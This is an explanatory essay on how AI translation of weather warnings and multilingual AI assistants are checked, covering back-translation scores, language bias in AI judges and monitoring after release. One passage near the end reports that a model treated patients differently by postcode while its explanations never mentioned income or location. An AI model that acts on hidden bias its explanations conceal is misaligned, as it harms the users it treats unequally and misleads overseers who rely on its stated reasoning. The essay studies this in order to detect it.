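The National Weather Service stopped translating its alerts for most of April 2025 because its contract with LILT had lapsed. *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* (Kemp, 2025) reported that emergency managers in King County, Washington, had relied on the translations. State law requires alerts for people with limited English, which in that county means issuing them in at least two dozen languages. According to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025), the service's parent agency announced on April 24 that it had reinstated the contract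 and expected translations to resume by April 28.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* quotes accuracy scores above 95%, which measure how well the AI predicted the words human translators chose in the hurricane pilot. LILT doesn't calculate these scores for its fully automatic tool, which the service uses for urgent warnings.

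The service therefore built its own checks. A second AI, not trained on weather texts, turns each translation back into English. Software then compares the result with the original using five scores, and a dashboard shows staff which products and languages need attention. The two most important scores are BLEU, which counts matching words and short phrases, and COMET, which uses a neural network to compare meaning.

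An example from Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues shows that the scores can be misleading for short phrases. The AI's Spanish version of "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human translation, and it translated back into English as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". The French version differed from the human translation and translated back as "Tropical weather forecast", yet it did better than the Spanish on four of the five scores.

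Readers of the translation website can also give each translation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and human reviewers correct any that get a thumbs-down. This may catch garbled sentences, but someone who finds a tornado warning mild has no reason to press thumbs-down unless she knows it should have sounded stronger.

### Why lost urgency can pass a back-translation

If the second AI translates *aviso de tornado* as "tornado warning", its official English equivalent, the back-translation matches the original perfectly, even though Spanish speakers rated *aviso* as one of the least urgent words they saw. They rated *alerta de tornado* higher, but it would probably come back as "tornado alert" and match only one word out of two, so the check would favour the weaker warning.

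The programme has already had a similar problem. Its San Juan forecasters used *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but when the service asked bilingual staff from different backgrounds, it found that Cubans and Mexicans didn't recognize the word. An English back-translation would presumably not have revealed this. The service now uses *tormenta eléctrica* or *tormenta*.

Back-translation can even miss a change in literal meaning. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in translated farm machinery manuals across 24 languages. Some errors weakened "must" to "should" or "may". An ordinary back-translator revealed 94% of these weakened instructions. After training on the manufacturer's other manuals, it revealed only 30%, because it often restored the "must" that the manuals usually contained. Its translation-quality scores nevertheless rose. The weather service was therefore right to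 choose a separate AI without this kind of training.

Oksanen also trained a model to report differences between the English and its translation. It caught 96% of the weakened instructions, but most of its alerts on a sample of real Finnish translations were false. The model looks for differences in meaning, so it may well accept *aviso*.

Some evidence supports back-translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between models' scores on a back-translation test and users' ratings of those models. But the study compared six whole models, and Oksanen cites earlier work in which the scores were much less reliable for single sentences. A developer could use back-translation to choose a model and to find gross errors, but not to approve a single warning.

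A warning can be good even if its back-translation is bad. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated the correct Spanish term for "storm surge" into English as "cyclonic dizziness".

### AI judges have their own language bias

Developers often have another AI grade an assistant's answers, because human raters are slow and expensive. This AI judge may use its scale differently in each language, just as people do. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on the same answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Languages with less training text, such as Hindi and Hebrew, tended to get higher scores than English, French and Italian.

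Developers often validate a judge by checking whether it can tell which of two answers in the same language is better, but that comparison doesn't reveal bias between languages. The judges that Zhou and colleagues studied were right more than 90% of the time on this check. Yet when the researchers set one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. The study covered quality and safety, not urgency. If urgency scores have a similar bias, a Hindi warning that is half a point too mild could look fine.

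Comparing answers in two languages side by side doesn't solve the problem. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges then preferred the English answer, whether or not it was correct. This is consistent with the higher scores for Hindi, since a judge can score a Hindi answer generously on its own and still choose the English one when comparing the two. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that changing the language reversed 10% to 14% of verdicts.

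A team can test its judge by deliberately damaging good answers, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does. For warnings, the team could remove the deadline or change "You need to" to "You might want to", then check whether the judge detects the change in every language. A judge that passes could help order warnings within one language. People should still measure the gap between languages, at least until the judge's scores have matched native speakers' ratings on a large sample.

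### What to monitor after release

A developer can measure bias by testing the assistant on a fixed set of scenarios in each language and comparing how often it sends the user to an emergency room. Comparing these rates among real users isn't enough, because Hindi speakers, for example, may be younger than Japanese speakers or ask about different symptoms. The developer can also rerun the scenarios whenever the model or its instructions change. Some scenarios should stay secret so that nobody trains the model on them.

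Results for one model are weak evidence about another. In Wong's postcode experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room 11.4 points more often for patients from poorer areas, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference. Telling Gemini to ignore where people live reduced its overall gap to 5.8 points but widened the gap in one of the six pairs. A developer therefore needs to retest after a fix, using scenarios other than the one that prompted it.

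Monitoring should also focus on what the assistant recommends, because its explanations may not reveal a bias. In its 2,100 answers to messages with a postcode, Gemini never mentioned income, cost or location.

Real conversations are still useful for noticing sudden changes. If the share of Hindi answers that recommend emergency care halves in the week of an update, the update is a more likely cause than a change in the users. Clinicians who speak the language should also read a sample of the answers, including those that told people not to worry. Users are likely to complain about a needless trip to hospital, but someone who was wrongly reassured may never connect what happened later with the assistant's answer.

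With users' permission, the developer could ask them a week after a warning what they did and what a doctor found. Many won't reply, and those who became seriously ill may be the least likely to. But the replies would show whether speakers of one language act on "see a doctor today" less often than speakers of another, which testing the wording alone can't show.
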